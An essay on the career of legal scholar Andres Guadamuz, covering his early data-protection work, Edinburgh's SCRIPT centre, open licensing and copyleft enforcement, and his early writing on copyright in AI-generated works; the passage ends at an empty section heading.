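# Andres Guadamuz: an academic career from Edinburgh to Sussex, and the path to AI and copyright

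## Education and the Edinburgh years, to 2013

Andres Guadamuz is a Costa Rican legal scholar whose research covers artificial intelligence and copyright, open licensing, cryptocurrencies and smart contracts (agreements that run as computer code). His University of Sussex profile page, *Andres Guadamuz*, lists him in 2026 as Reader in Intellectual Property Law and Editor in Chief of the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*. Many readers know him better as TechnoLlama, the name of his blog on technology law.

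Copyright is an author's legal right to control the copying, publication and adaptation of a work, such as a novel, photograph, song or computer program. Anyone else who wants to copy the work normally needs a licence, which is the owner's permission, usually on conditions such as payment or credit. Legal rules called exceptions allow some uses without a licence, and a common one covers quotation for criticism. Many disputes in Guadamuz's field are about whether a new technology makes a copy at all and, if it does, whether a licence or an exception covers it.

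Academic job titles mean different things in different countries. A Lecturer at a British university usually holds a full academic post, with both teaching and research. The next rank is Senior Lecturer, followed by Reader, which universities award largely for research, and then Professor.

### Degrees and first articles

*Andres Guadamuz*, a short 2011 biography from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists three qualifications before his doctorate: a law degree, an LLM (a master's degree in law) in International Commercial Law from the University of Hull, and an MPhil (a research degree below the doctorate) from Queen's University Belfast. The wording leaves it unclear whether Hull awarded the law degree as well as the LLM, and the date of the law degree is also unclear.

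He was at Queen's by 30 June 2000, when one of his earliest articles, *Habeas Data*, appeared. It described a Latin American legal remedy that had received almost no attention outside the region (Guadamuz, 2000). The remedy's name, modelled on habeas corpus, means "you should have the data". A person who wants to know what a register holds about them files a complaint with a court, typically a constitutional one. The court can order that the information be disclosed and, depending on the country, corrected, updated or destroyed.

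Most of the article compares national versions. Brazil created the right in 1988, but it covered only access to and correction of data in databanks of a public character. Paraguay added updating and destruction in 1992. Peru's 1993 version prohibited the circulation of incorrect data but required only the press to correct mistakes, and the legislature exempted the press two years later. Argentina combined the earlier powers in 1994 and protected journalists' sources. Costa Rica was discussing a bill that would also have let people add data to a register.

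Data protection also mattered commercially, because the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 restricted transfers of personal data to countries without an "adequate" level of protection. The United States had just negotiated a voluntary scheme, Safe Harbour, to keep data moving across the Atlantic. Guadamuz offered habeas data as a "Third Way". It went further than American self-regulation, and existing courts could run it without a new European-style agency, which made it cheap for developing countries. He concluded that the countries that had adopted it met the EU's adequacy test.

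That conclusion went further than the evidence supported. The European guidelines that Guadamuz quoted contain six principles, including security and limits on passing data onward, but a right to complain to a court mainly serves the principle of access and correction. His two best examples of the right in use were a Paraguayan police archive, which exposed atrocities, and an Argentine ruling that helped families of the disappeared to seek police and military files. Both concern the records of dictatorships, not commercial databases. He also conceded that the courts were often understaffed and that the remedy would be hard to use against a company abroad.

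Guadamuz returned to the question within eighteen months in *Habeas Data vs the European Data Protection Directive* (2001), a revised version in which he said that events in Europe and Latin America had forced him to amend some of the original conclusions. Argentina, for example, had passed a European-style data protection statute, which he thought made the older right less clear. The byline reads "LLM, PhD Student, Queen's University of Belfast". His 2011 biography lists an MPhil from Belfast, and he eventually received his doctorate from Edinburgh, more than eleven years after that byline.

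The other early titles are more commercial. The publication list on Guadamuz's blog includes a 2000 article on technology transfer, "The Future of Technology Transfer in the Global Village", published in the journal he now edits. In 2003 he published a chapter on whether electronic money was a viable payment system and an article on the legal implications of consumer-to-consumer sales on eBay, and in 2004 he published a piece on PayPal.

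By 6 December 2002, Guadamuz's byline described him as a law lecturer at the University of Edinburgh. The article with that byline, *Trouble with Prime Numbers* (Guadamuz, 2002), is closer to his later work. It deals with the scrambling system that film companies used to stop people copying DVDs. A group of Norwegian programmers found that one software player, XingDVD, left its decryption key exposed. They used that key to work out more than 170 others and wrote a small program, DeCSS, that copied a disc's contents to a file. The industry went to court in California and New York. Programmers responded by printing the code on T-shirts and coffee mugs, and one of them, Phil Carmody, turned it into a prime number.

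A computer stores every program as a string of ones and zeros, which is also a number. Carmody found a prime which, written in base 16, is a compressed file containing the DeCSS source code. This raised the question of whether a court could forbid people to post a number. Courts already disagreed about links, as the New York court had ordered a magazine to stop linking to sites that offered DeCSS, while the Californian court had declined to ban linking. Guadamuz took the prime numbers as a sign that the internet's "determined technocratic elites" would not be easy to stop. He made the remark in passing in 2002, and by 2011 he had a theory to go with it.

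### SCRIPT and its journal

Edinburgh had a research centre for these subjects. Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, wrote in a biography hosted by WIPO that in 1999 she and three colleagues formed SCRIPT, the Scottish Centre for Research into Intellectual Property and Technology. In 2001 the centre won £850,000 for a five-year programme from the Arts and Humanities Research Board, the public funder that later became a research council. Edwards regretted that the centre had to give up its acronym in return, though the acronym later came back into use.

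*Scottish Research Centre for IP and Technology Law (SCRIPT)*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of British research facilities, dates the centre's start to 1998, under the name of a law firm, Shepherd and Wedderburn. Edwards's date of 1999 seems more likely, because Edwards was a founder and was writing only a few years later, but the two accounts may be counting from different beginnings. The directory lists Graeme Laurie, Hector MacQueen and Charlotte Waelde as the other founding co-directors, and dates the publicly funded centre from 1 April 2002. Funding ended in 2012. In *SCRIPT a legacy of vitality* (2015), former members recalled an "immensely busy and highly privileged time", with enough money over ten years to build networks across intellectual property, information technology and medical law.

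In *New beginnings* (2011), a farewell post on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz wrote that he had been in Edinburgh since 2002, was Lecturer in E-commerce Law, and had resigned in August 2010, effective 1 January 2011. The December 2002 byline is consistent with this, although neither source gives the month he started.

The dates of his other role, Associate Director of SCRIPT, are less certain. re:publica's conference biography, *Andres Guadamuz*, mentions it alongside the lectureship without dates. WIPO still listed him in the post in 2011, after the lectureship had ended. In January 2012 he wrote that his editorial work had outlasted all his other Edinburgh commitments. Taken literally, this means he had left the associate directorship by then.

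That editorial work was for SCRIPTed, the centre's online journal. According to Guadamuz in TechnoLlama's *Confessions of an open access editor*, Edwards and Laurie had the idea in 2003 and borrowed the American practice of using students as editors. Guadamuz (2004) announced the launch to a mailing list of internet researchers on 18 March of that year. He was technical editor from the start, and every four months he did nothing but edit the articles and put them online. The articles were free to read, which was then unusual for a law journal.

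He enjoyed the work but was a little unhappy that mainstream academics, as he saw it, did not regard an online journal as equal to a printed one, and that his hours fitted none of the categories universities use to measure their staff. In January 2012 he moved the journal from Edinburgh's servers to WordPress, a blogging program. McMahon and Downey (2013) reported in *Editorial* that he was giving up the post at the end of 2013 and staying on as an adviser. By their count, the journal had published 155 articles and 94 book reviews over its ten volumes, excluding the issue in which they were writing.

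### The internet as a network

The main product of the SCRIPT years was a book, *Networks, Complexity and Internet Regulation* (Guadamuz, 2011), which applied network science to the question of why governments find the internet so hard to regulate. Guadamuz had first tried the idea on copyright, in an article and a book chapter of 2007. His doctorate came after his Edinburgh lectureship. In February 2013 he submitted the book to Edinburgh for a PhD by publication, which is awarded for published work together with a commentary on it. The thesis, which has the same title (Guadamuz, 2013), consists of the book's eight chapters and a Critical Review of about forty pages.

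In network science, a network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as websites and the hyperlinks between them, or people and their acquaintances. In some networks nearly every node has about the same number of links, but in a scale-free network most nodes have very few and a handful, called hubs, have a great many. The numbers follow a power law. Suppose that 1,024 nodes have one link each, and that the number of nodes falls with the square of the number of links. Then 256 nodes have two links, 64 have four, 16 have eight, 4 have sixteen, and one has thirty-two. Each time the number of links doubles, the number of nodes falls to a quarter. This ratio is the same throughout the range, so the network has no typical number of links per node, which is why it is called "scale-free". Human height is different, since nobody is thirty-two times as tall as the most common height. Guadamuz illustrated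 power laws with the populations of American cities, and also plotted one for US federal cases.

Hubs can form without anyone designing them if newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links. This process is self-organisation, the basis of the book's claim about law. The internet's order comes from millions of separate choices, so a law that assumes central control or equally important users is written for an internet that does not exist. Guadamuz argued that regulators must first understand how the network operates, and that those who ignore the empirical evidence will run into serious problems.

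His thesis uses file-sharing as its copyright case study and cites the lawsuits over it. The first famous service, Napster, kept a central index of which user had which song, so record companies could stop it by suing one firm. Successors such as Grokster and Kazaa gave users software that let their computers search one another. The companies behind them also lost in court, but people who already had the software could keep sharing without them. Record labels also sued individuals, including Jammie Thomas and Joel Tenenbaum. BitTorrent, which came next, breaks a file into pieces that downloaders pass to each other, and a server called a tracker lists who else is taking part. In 2009 a Stockholm court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, the best-known tracker site. Elsewhere, rights holders targeted internet providers.

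With the steps between the doublings filled in, the made-up network above has about 1,650 nodes, and 62 per cent of them have only one link. Suing a user picked at random will therefore most likely remove one link, while closing the biggest hub removes thirty-two. Napster was a hub, while suing Thomas was much closer to picking a user at random. But a self-organising network can replace a lost hub. When a tracker site closes, its users can move to the next one, which then grows for the same reason the first did. In the caption to a chart of tracker sites, Guadamuz asked whether they too form a long tail, with a few giants followed by a very large number of small sites. If they do, closing the giants one by one would take a long time.

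The same chapter applies the curve to markets for culture. Concert revenue goes disproportionately to a few stars, and Guadamuz reproduced figures for the top performers' share from 1982 to 2003. A popular theory held, by contrast, that online shops would make money from the long tail of obscure works. Guadamuz seems to have had some doubts about it, since he headed one section "Long tail or tall tales?", but he went on to sketch a copyright policy with the long tail in mind.

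The theory makes a good case against enforcement that ignores network structure, but a much weaker case that enforcement cannot work, since a map of the hubs is as useful to the police as to anyone else. Guadamuz plainly saw this. His chapter on cybercrime covers the analysis of suspects' social networks, using the phone calls in a British surveillance operation as an example, and his conclusion has a chart of the Egyptian internet shutting down in 2011, when the government had the country's providers disconnect it. A state can do this when its traffic runs through a few gateways. Network scientists have argued over how many real networks follow a strict power law, because other lopsided curves often fit the same data about as well. I think the legal argument survives this, because it depends on the existence of hubs and not on an exact formula.

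The Critical Review describes the work's contribution under the headings of evidence-based policy-making, centrality and copyright enforcement, resilience, and privacy, then discusses the debate between an open and a closed internet. The thesis addresses its limits in a closing section on reductionism, the habit of explaining a complicated thing entirely by its simplest parts, which is the obvious criticism of a lawyer who uses mathematics from physics.

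The thesis gives conflicting terms for its reuse. Its title page releases the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets others adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they share the result on the same terms. The licence printed in full a few pages later forbids adaptations. Edinburgh's standard cover sheet, which comes before both, requires the author's written permission for long quotations.

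### Return to Costa Rica

When Guadamuz left Edinburgh, he meant to leave academic life. He wrote on TechnoLlama that he had never intended to stay in it for more than ten years, and that he was going home to join the family business, which developed educational software. He would keep the blog, and he hoped that working in the industry would make it more practical. His friend Mathias Klang did not believe he was leaving for good and commented, "You'll be back". The post does not name the family firm. In 2011, WIPO described him as Vice President at Innova Technology, a software firm in Costa Rica, and as the representative of Creative Commons at WIPO. Neither source describes his day-to-day work at the company or gives the date he left.

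## Open licences and Creative Commons

Guadamuz had been writing about shared works for eight years when he spoke for Creative Commons at WIPO in April 2010. He wrote mostly about open licences, which are standard public permissions that let anyone use, copy and usually adapt a work on stated conditions.

### How an open licence works

Copyright arises automatically, so someone who finds a photograph online normally has to trace the owner and ask permission to use it. With an open licence, the owner gives permission in advance by attaching a standard text to the work. Anyone who follows its conditions can then use the work free of charge without contacting her. The conditions are enforceable because she still owns the copyright, and anyone who ignores them is copying without permission.

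Programmers developed open licences first. The Free Software Foundation, an American campaign group, wanted people to be free to run, study, pass on and improve programs, but companies took shared code, altered it a little and sold it as a closed product. Copyleft addresses this by requiring adapted versions to be shared on the same terms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). A programmer who distributes a modified GPL program must license the new version under the GPL and supply its source code, the text that programmers write and read.

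Creative Commons, a nonprofit founded in 2001, offers similar licences for texts, images and music. Attribution, the most basic condition, requires users to credit the author. The non-commercial condition rules out uses intended mainly for commercial advantage or payment. Share-alike is a form of copyleft, and no derivatives forbids adaptations.

Guadamuz licensed his 2011 book under attribution, non-commercial and share-alike conditions. Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a flooded street under the same conditions. A residents' group can print it in its free newsletter if it credits her and refers to the licence. An art student can turn it into a poster, but must let other people copy and alter the poster on the same terms. A newspaper that wants to use the picture to help sell copies has to ask the photographer, who can charge a fee. If the paper prints it without asking, she can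 sue for infringement.

The residents' group does not have to put its whole newsletter under Marta's licence, because share-alike applies to adaptations and not to collections that include the work unaltered. A US court made this distinction in a case that Guadamuz (2015) covered in *US Court interprets copyleft clause in Creative Commons licenses*. A map publisher had put a share-alike photograph on the cover of an atlas, and the court rejected the photographer's argument that the atlas should have carried the same licence.

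### Licence or contract

In the early 2000s no court had ruled on a copyleft clause, and lawyers disagreed about whether an open licence was a bare permission or a contract. A bare permission only makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful, as a dinner invitation lets a guest enter a house without trespassing, whereas both sides can enforce a contract. If someone breaks the conditions of a bare permission, the owner can sue for copyright infringement. Under a contract, the owner can also sue for the broken promise and perhaps ask a court to order the other side to keep it. A contract also protects the user, because the owner has to honour it but can usually withdraw a bare permission.

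In *Viral contracts or unenforceable documents* (Guadamuz González, 2003), Guadamuz examined the GPL under European law because most of the existing literature was American. The *European Intellectual Property Review* published the article in 2004. "Viral contract" was Margaret Radin's term for an agreement whose obligations pass to each new recipient, and Guadamuz asked whether those obligations really do pass on.

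Guadamuz looked first at consumer protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. He thought a copyleft clause would probably survive this test. It burdens users by preventing them from making the code proprietary, but every software licence burdens users in some way, the clause is clear, and anyone who dislikes it can choose another program. He also thought a challenge under competition law was unlikely to succeed, since few copyleft licensors dominate a market.

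A licence was harder to enforce against someone who had not received the program directly from the licensor. Suppose that Ann releases a program under the GPL, Ben passes it to Carol, and Carol sells a closed version. A contract generally binds only the people who made it. Guadamuz reasoned that Carol's contract was with Ben, so Ann could not sue Carol for breaking it. He gave "a definitive yes" to whether Ann could sue for copyright infringement, provided that Carol had copied a substantial part of Ann's code, because copyright does not depend on who handed over the copy.

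The contract part of this argument is doubtful. Section 6 of the GPL version then in force gave every new recipient a licence directly from the original licensor. On that wording, Carol's licence comes from Ann, and if it is a contract, Ann is a party to it. The copyright part is sound, and it mattered more to programmers, who could enforce copyleft without settling the contract question.

By March 2006 Guadamuz was arguing on a mailing list about whether the GPL is a contract. His opponents followed Eben Moglen, the lawyer most associated with the slogan that it is a licence and not a contract. Moglen reasoned that a contract is an exchange of obligations, while the GPL is one-sided. In TechnoLlama's *A licence or a contract*, Guadamuz replied that this assumed American law. Common law systems such as those of England and the United States require "consideration", meaning each side gives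 something in return. Scotland and the civil law countries do not, so a one-sided promise can be a contract there.

He also attacked Moglen's account of enforcement, in which the owner sues for infringement and leaves the user to prove permission. He wrote that this made every use an infringement until proven otherwise, and asked readers to imagine Bill Gates saying it. This objection was weaker, since American defendants who rely on a licence generally have to show that they have one, whatever its legal nature. In the comments, Karl-Friedrich Lenz made a better case for Moglen's side, arguing that a copyright holder can give permission by a one-sided declaration, and that treating it as a contract only adds the question of what counts as acceptance.

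Guadamuz returned to the subject in a 2009 article in the *University of La Verne Law Review*, "The License/Contract Dichotomy in Open Licenses", which compared legal systems. The American scholars Hillman and O'Rourke also disagreed with Moglen, arguing in *Rethinking Consideration in the Electronic Age* that open source licences have consideration and are contracts even by the American test.

American courts have since accepted both routes. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a federal appeals court held in 2008 that an owner could treat the breach of an open source licence as copyright infringement. A court accepted the contract route in 2017, in a dispute over Ghostscript, a program that its owner, Artifex, offers either under the GPL or for a fee. Techdirt's *US Court Upholds Enforceability Of GNU GPL* recounts that Artifex accused Hancom, a South Korean company, of building Ghostscript into its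 word processor without paying or releasing its source code. Hancom replied that it had never signed anything and that copyright law displaced any contract claim. According to the law firm WSGR, the court refused to dismiss the case.

Guadamuz (2017) headed his post on the ruling *US court declares GPL is a contract*, and called the underlying debate one of the most "archaic" in law. The headline went too far, because the court had only refused to dismiss the claim, which allowed it to proceed. Before the parties settled, the court held, as the software company Black Duck reported, that Artifex could base its claim for money on the commercial fee that Hancom had not paid. That matters to any owner who offers the same program under both a free and a commercial licence, because the commercial fee can be used to work out what is owed when someone breaks the free licence.

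### Scotland, Costa Rica and Geneva

Guadamuz ended his 2004 article by calling for European versions of copyleft licences. Creative Commons was then adapting its licences to national laws, a process it called porting, and it worked with SCRIPT on a Scottish version. A draft issued on 28 February 2005 included notes stating that the licence was a contract under Scots law and that users could therefore rely on it (Creative Commons Scotland, 2005). Consumer regulations required plain language, so the drafters replaced "private monetary compensation" with "payment". The draft also offered each new recipient a licence directly from the original owner.

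The date Guadamuz became a leader of this project is uncertain. Creative Commons (2005) announced the finished Scottish licences on 2 December 2005 and named Hector MacQueen and the Scottish barrister Jonathan Mitchell as the two project leads. The announcement mentions Guadamuz only as a co-director of the research centre. Creative Commons' *UK* (2008), a page posted on 6 March 2008, lists him as a third lead. His contributor profile at Internet Policy Review, *Andrés Guadamuz*, dates his involvement from 2005.

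*The Common Information Environment and Creative Commons* (Barker, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) examined whether Creative Commons licences would suit material made with public money, for a group of British public bodies that included the British Library and the BBC. Guadamuz wrote the report with two others from Edinburgh and two from a company called Intrallect. They held three workshops for a total of 27 rights holders, and one for 20 users. The rights holders suggested 48 kinds of material, and the team analysed 28 of them in detail.

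A quarter of the 28 could not be released under any Creative Commons licence, usually because the organisation hoped to sell the material or because it contained other people's work. One museum would release low-resolution images of its paintings but keep the high-resolution ones to earn money. Rights holders chose a non-commercial licence for another 67 per cent, which left about 8 per cent open to commercial use. The authors nevertheless recommended that public bodies allow reuse unless they had a good reason not to, and allow commercial reuse wherever possible. This advice went further than their evidence suggested public bodies would accept, though they acknowledged that the workshops represented a limited group. It did fit what users had told them. Schools, for example, increasingly needed to earn revenue and could not always promise that a use would stay non-commercial.

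Guadamuz's Costa Rican role is better documented. In *Introducing CC Costa Rica and CC Iceland*, Thorne (2009) announced on 1 December 2009 that he would port the licences while continuing to lead in Scotland. Rolando Coto-Solano and Carlos Saborío led the public side of the project, which the University of Costa Rica hosted. The team put its draft on a wiki for comment in 2010. The licences came out at the start of 2011, as Guadamuz (2011) wrote in *Creative Commons and international private law*. The contributor profile from his time as a Senior Lecturer at Sussex adds "and now the UK" to his Creative Commons work, but does not give his duties or a starting date for the UK role.

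Guadamuz represented Creative Commons at WIPO's Committee on Development and Intellectual Property, which deals with matters of concern to developing countries. Creative Commons could attend and comment as an observer. On 26 April 2010 he read a statement about the organisation's work, including a planned tool for labelling works in the public domain. On his blog, he later posted the text that Creative Commons had vetted and admitted to "a couple of errors" in the version he had read aloud. He spoke again in November 2011, and Creative Commons (2012) reported that he was back in Geneva for the committee's May 2012 session. By November 2016, according to Creative Commons (2016), Delia Browne was attending WIPO meetings for the organisation. It is not known when Guadamuz gave up the role.

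### Giving up copyright altogether

In one of his 2011 interventions, published on TechnoLlama as *Creative Commons statement on the public domain at WIPO*, Guadamuz urged the committee to act on a recommendation by the Belgian scholar Séverine Dusollier. She had proposed that the law recognise an author's right to give up copyright voluntarily, and had suggested more research. The committee then agreed to a study, and WIPO commissioned Guadamuz to write it.

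Guadamuz (2014), in *Comparative Analysis of National Approaches on Voluntary Copyright Relinquishment*, examined whether authors can give up their copyright in nine countries that WIPO's members had chosen. Most people he asked assumed that they could. He read the statutes and any commentary and case law, though he found almost no court decisions. Chile, Colombia, India and Kenya allow authors to give up copyright, but the position is unclear in Brazil, China, Egypt, France and South Korea. Chile's statute expressly places works in the public domain when their owners renounce protection. Brazil's lets authors "dispose" of their works but does not list renunciation among the ways a work can enter the public domain.

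The main obstacle is moral rights, which let authors insist on being named and object to damaging changes. Eight of the nine countries do not let authors waive these rights, and India's position is unclear. Where the law separates moral rights from economic ones, authors may be able to give up the economic rights alone. Guadamuz also discussed German law, which was not in the survey. It treats the two kinds of rights as inseparable, so authors there can license their works but cannot give up their copyright.

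His practical answer was CC0, a Creative Commons document in which the author gives up all rights as far as the law allows. Where the law does not allow this, the author instead grants everyone a free and irrevocable licence to use the work for any purpose. The reader of a French novel released under CC0 therefore need not know whether the waiver or the licence took effect.

Guadamuz had represented the organisation that made the tool he was recommending, and had asked WIPO on its behalf to pursue the same question. His legal reasoning does not depend on this connection, and he also described a rival document for databases that works in the same way. He had less evidence on whether authors might regret an irrevocable gift. He considered the worry mostly abstract because the known users were institutions, such as the British Library and CERN, that understood what they were doing. But Dusollier's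 proposed safeguards were meant for individual authors, and Guadamuz had found few such authors to study.

### The case for openness in 2026

In a TechnoLlama post of May 2026, Guadamuz wrote that his core specialisation is openness: open source software, open access publishing and freely licensed content. Readers who know him for his work on AI would probably name that instead, which he called wrong, "or at least premature". He also described openness as the subject of his first publications, which is roughly right, except for his early work on habeas data. His publication list contains nine articles and chapters on open licensing and sharing from 2002 to 2013, and none after that.

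He said he stopped because "all of the interesting legal debates were over". Courts in many countries had upheld open licences, and the GPL and the Creative Commons licences had reached mature versions. Some problems remained with patents, databases and the ability of programs to work together. He is right about validity. The contract question is less settled in America, where the Ghostscript case ended before trial, but copyright owners usually don't need an answer to it.

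Guadamuz returned to the subject because people were forgetting it. His law students used Wikipedia but had often never heard of open source or Creative Commons. So he explained the basic idea again, that people share their work with a community because others in it do the same. His example was Kevin MacLeod, a composer whose freely licensed music appears in tens of thousands of YouTube videos by people who might not have been able to pay for any.

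Large companies can also use openly licensed work, and many people on the left now see open source as unpaid labour for them. For example, a volunteer maintains a program, and a corporation builds a product on it and keeps the profit. Creative Commons itself has described developers of large AI models as training on billions of openly licensed works "without giving back".

Guadamuz accepts the description but rejects the conclusion. He wrote that authors can use non-commercial or copyleft conditions to limit what companies do, but that code that is free to a developer in a poor country is also free to Apple and Microsoft. He considers this trade-off worthwhile because it benefits the greatest number of people. He made a similar argument in 2003, telling free software advocates that they could not prize freedom and also "begrudge those who will use that freedom" for purposes they disliked.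 In 2026 he added that open alternatives are the only way to depend less on big technology companies, since two decades of shaming people for using those companies' products had failed.

Closing the commons would hurt small users more than Apple, which is a good reason to keep it open. But keeping it open does not help the volunteers who give up their evenings to contribute. Guadamuz noted that open access works well in universities partly because public money pays for the research, and most people who share code or music have no such funder. He cheerfully admits that he has not always chosen open software himself. He gave up Linux, the free operating system, when he saw that Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons, used a MacBook. He still has a Mac, but he recently put Linux back on an old gaming computer to run open source AI models.

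## Sussex, the journal and the first work on AI authorship, 2013 to 2021

Guadamuz returned to academic life at the University of Sussex less than three years after leaving Edinburgh, as Mathias Klang had predicted. The earliest dated record of him there is an entry for his 2011 book in the university's repository, posted on 4 September 2013. Universities use such repositories for their own staff's work, so he had probably started by then, but the month is not known.

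The programme of the 2015 Creative Commons summit listed Guadamuz as a Senior Lecturer and as an associate researcher at CREATe, a British copyright research centre. re:publica also listed him as a Senior Lecturer in 2018, and he used the title in a submission to WIPO in early 2020. By 2023 OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, was listing him as Reader and as Editor in Chief of the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*. He was promoted to Reader between early 2020 and 2023, but the exact year is uncertain.

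It is also unclear when he took over the journal and from whom. His 2018 biography does not mention the job. John Wiley & Sons publishes the *Journal of World Intellectual Property* every March, July and November, according to Wikipedia. The journal covers international and comparative law, with a long-standing interest in the World Trade Organization and TRIPS, the treaty that sets minimum standards of intellectual property for the organization's members. The editor in chief of a peer-reviewed journal normally chooses which submissions to send to outside experts and decides, on their advice, which to print. Wikipedia dates the journal to 1999, but Guadamuz's 2000 article appeared in volume 3, which suggests it began in 1998.

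Guadamuz wrote for the journal long before he edited it. After the 2000 article on technology transfer, it published his "The 'New Sharing Ethic' in Cyberspace" in 2002. He also lists two articles published there while he was editor, one on the EU's AI Act in 2025 and a joint one in 2026. Journals usually ask another editor to handle papers by their own editors.

### The blog as a testing ground

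Guadamuz started his blog, TechnoLlama, on Blogspot on 20 October 2004. His first proper post announced a lecture at Edinburgh by the writer Cory Doctorow, and for a year he posted mostly links and conference news. He recalled in the blog's twentieth-anniversary post that he noticed he had an audience only when he began writing longer pieces, particularly on open source licences and Creative Commons. In April 2009 he moved the blog to its own site, unsure whether his readers would follow. In *Blogging*, he reported about 80,000 views for 2011 and 98,000 visits for 2012.

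Readership of Guadamuz's blog fell around 2020, and by February 2021 he was seriously considering closing it. Readers returned during the craze for NFTs, digital tokens that people traded as if they were certificates of ownership for pictures and other files. Guadamuz had been writing about the underlying technology for years. When interest in NFTs faded in 2022, interest in AI image generators brought even more readers to the blog.

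The blog is also where he drafts his research. He described his routine in a 2022 post on TechnoLlama. He tweets about a subject, blogs about it, combines the results into an article, posts it on SSRN (a site for sharing research papers) for comments, and then submits it for peer review. One advantage is that he finds out early which ideas attract no interest. A colleague once told him that blogging "does nothing for your career", and he replied "possibly true". His best counterexample is a July 2015 post that grew into his most-read article.

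### The Deep Dream experiment

The post was about Deep Dream, a program that Google had just released as open source. It uses a neural network, a kind of software that learns from examples, trained to recognise things in pictures. The network analyses an image in layers, with early layers responding to edges and strokes and later ones to more complex features, such as eyes. The user supplies a picture and picks a layer, but does not choose what the program adds. The program alters the picture to strengthen whatever that layer has detected. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a dog, the program makes it look more like one, and repeated passes can fill the sky with dogs.

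On 21 July Guadamuz (2015), in *Do androids dream of electric copyright?*, asked who owned the results. He had assumed the copyright belonged to whoever took the original photograph, so he had not thought this an interesting legal question. But many people were saying that nobody owned the images, since a machine had made them. So he took a picture of his own, uploaded it to a website that ran the program, selected "Filter 12" and got back what he called a nightmare.

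He wrote on TechnoLlama that in the UK he "unequivocally" owned the nightmare. He relied on section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work. Guadamuz had chosen the picture and set the program running. He thought the technical process was irrelevant and that authorship depended on who had made it happen.

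Even when an artistic work has an author, copyright protects it only if it is original. For the test of originality, Guadamuz turned to EU law, which then applied in Britain. In the *Infopaq* case of 2009, which concerned a Danish company that scanned newspapers and printed eleven-word extracts for its clients, the EU's Court of Justice held that a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation. Nobody owns single words, but a writer can show originality through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words, even in a short extract.

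Guadamuz thought his Deep Dream image qualified for copyright because his choice of picture reflected his personality. He also conceded that the program had done most of the work without him and that "one could make a strong argument to the contrary". He expected such an image to fail in the United States, where he considered the threshold much higher.

Using his own photograph made the test easier. Anyone who copied the nightmare would probably also have copied a recognisable part of the photograph, so he may not have needed section 9(3) to sue. When a program makes a picture from a typed description, the user has no original photograph to rely on.

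The statute also creates a difficulty, because section 9(3) applies only when a work has no human author. If choosing the photograph made the nightmare Guadamuz's own intellectual creation, he was an ordinary author and did not need the section. Otherwise he needed the section, but the image failed the originality test. Parliament did not face this difficulty in 1988, when British courts asked only whether an author had used enough skill, labour and judgement. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem as an apparent "legal contradiction". The government thinks a court is unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to do something, but it cannot say what an original work without a human author would be.

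### The monkey selfie

In the same post, Guadamuz wrote, "It's the monkey selfie all over again!" In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia had taken pictures of itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a British photographer. Slater objected when Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia, hosted one of the pictures as free for anyone to use because no human had taken it.

Guadamuz argued in a 2016 article for *Internet Policy Review* that Slater, the photographer, had a good claim to copyright under British and European law. Section 9(3) could not help Slater because it covers only computer-generated works, and a monkey had taken the photograph. Slater's claim depended entirely on originality, which meant asking whether a photographer's creative choices can count when someone or something else presses the shutter. European courts look at choices such as the framing, the lighting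 and the selection of the final image, and a person can make several of those before or after the shutter clicks.

The American lawsuit over the picture did not resolve this. An animal rights group sued Slater on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto, and the courts considered whether an animal could bring such a claim. The parties settled, agreeing that a share of the picture's future income would go to protecting the macaques' habitat. Slater had a better case for authorship than Guadamuz did, since Slater had travelled to Indonesia and worked with the animals, while Guadamuz had picked an option from a menu.

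### From blog post to article

Guadamuz turned the post into a talk for Gikii, a light-hearted workshop on law, technology and popular culture that met in Berlin in 2015, and later into a longer one for re:publica. The journal article, *Do androids dream of electric copyright?*, appeared in *Intellectual Property Quarterly* in April 2017. In it, Guadamuz mainly asked what should happen when a program makes most of the decisions but copyright law treats originality as a mark of the author's personality. He compared the law in the UK, the EU, the United States and Australia, and recommended the British rule.

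He then wrote two short versions of the paper, one for the news site The Conversation in June and one for *WIPO Magazine* in October. He reported on TechnoLlama that by August almost 8,000 people had read the Conversation article, while almost 200 had downloaded the full paper from SSRN. But the editors had titled the article "Should robot artists be given copyright protection?", and some readers assumed that he wanted rights for robots. One suggested he was protecting his own job. Guadamuz replied that he had never proposed giving copyright to machines. He was asking whether a person should own the work or nobody should.

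The magazine version ended by calling the rights of computers "a whole other story". Guadamuz (2026) returned to the subject nine years later in *Androids do dream of electric sheep, so where next for copyright?* He had long associated AI consciousness with unreasonable people at both extremes, but the growing abilities of AI were changing his attitude.

Guadamuz's (2017) main argument in *WIPO Magazine* was that companies might stop investing if they spent millions on a system that composes music for video games and anyone could then use the music without paying. By September 2019, he had described three camps on TechnoLlama. The first would leave machine-made works free for all to use, and he acknowledged that it seemed to have the most scholarly support. He belonged to the second, which favoured a rule like section 9(3). The third wanted a new right to protect investment, an idea that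 came mostly from Japanese policy papers.

Guadamuz made his case most fully in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy*, his 2020 submission to WIPO. He pointed out that the law already uses a legal fiction to allow companies to be authors, and asked why it could not use another for AI. He also proposed going back to rewarding effort. Some AI works take a great deal of effort, such as *The Next Rembrandt*, a computer-generated portrait whose makers spent eighteen months analysing 346 of Rembrandt's paintings to imitate his style. But someone who pasted an opening sentence into GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and pressed a button had done hardly anything original, Guadamuz wrote, so the resulting text would have no protection.

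He also cited a new court case. A Shanghai company had republished a stock market report written by Dreamwriter, a program that produced half a million articles a year for the Chinese technology company Tencent. A court in Shenzhen found the report original and awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan, about $216. Guadamuz took this as confirmation that a court can bypass the question of human authorship. The case is weaker support for section 9(3) itself, because China has no such provision and the court ruled for Tencent without one.

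### Programmer or user

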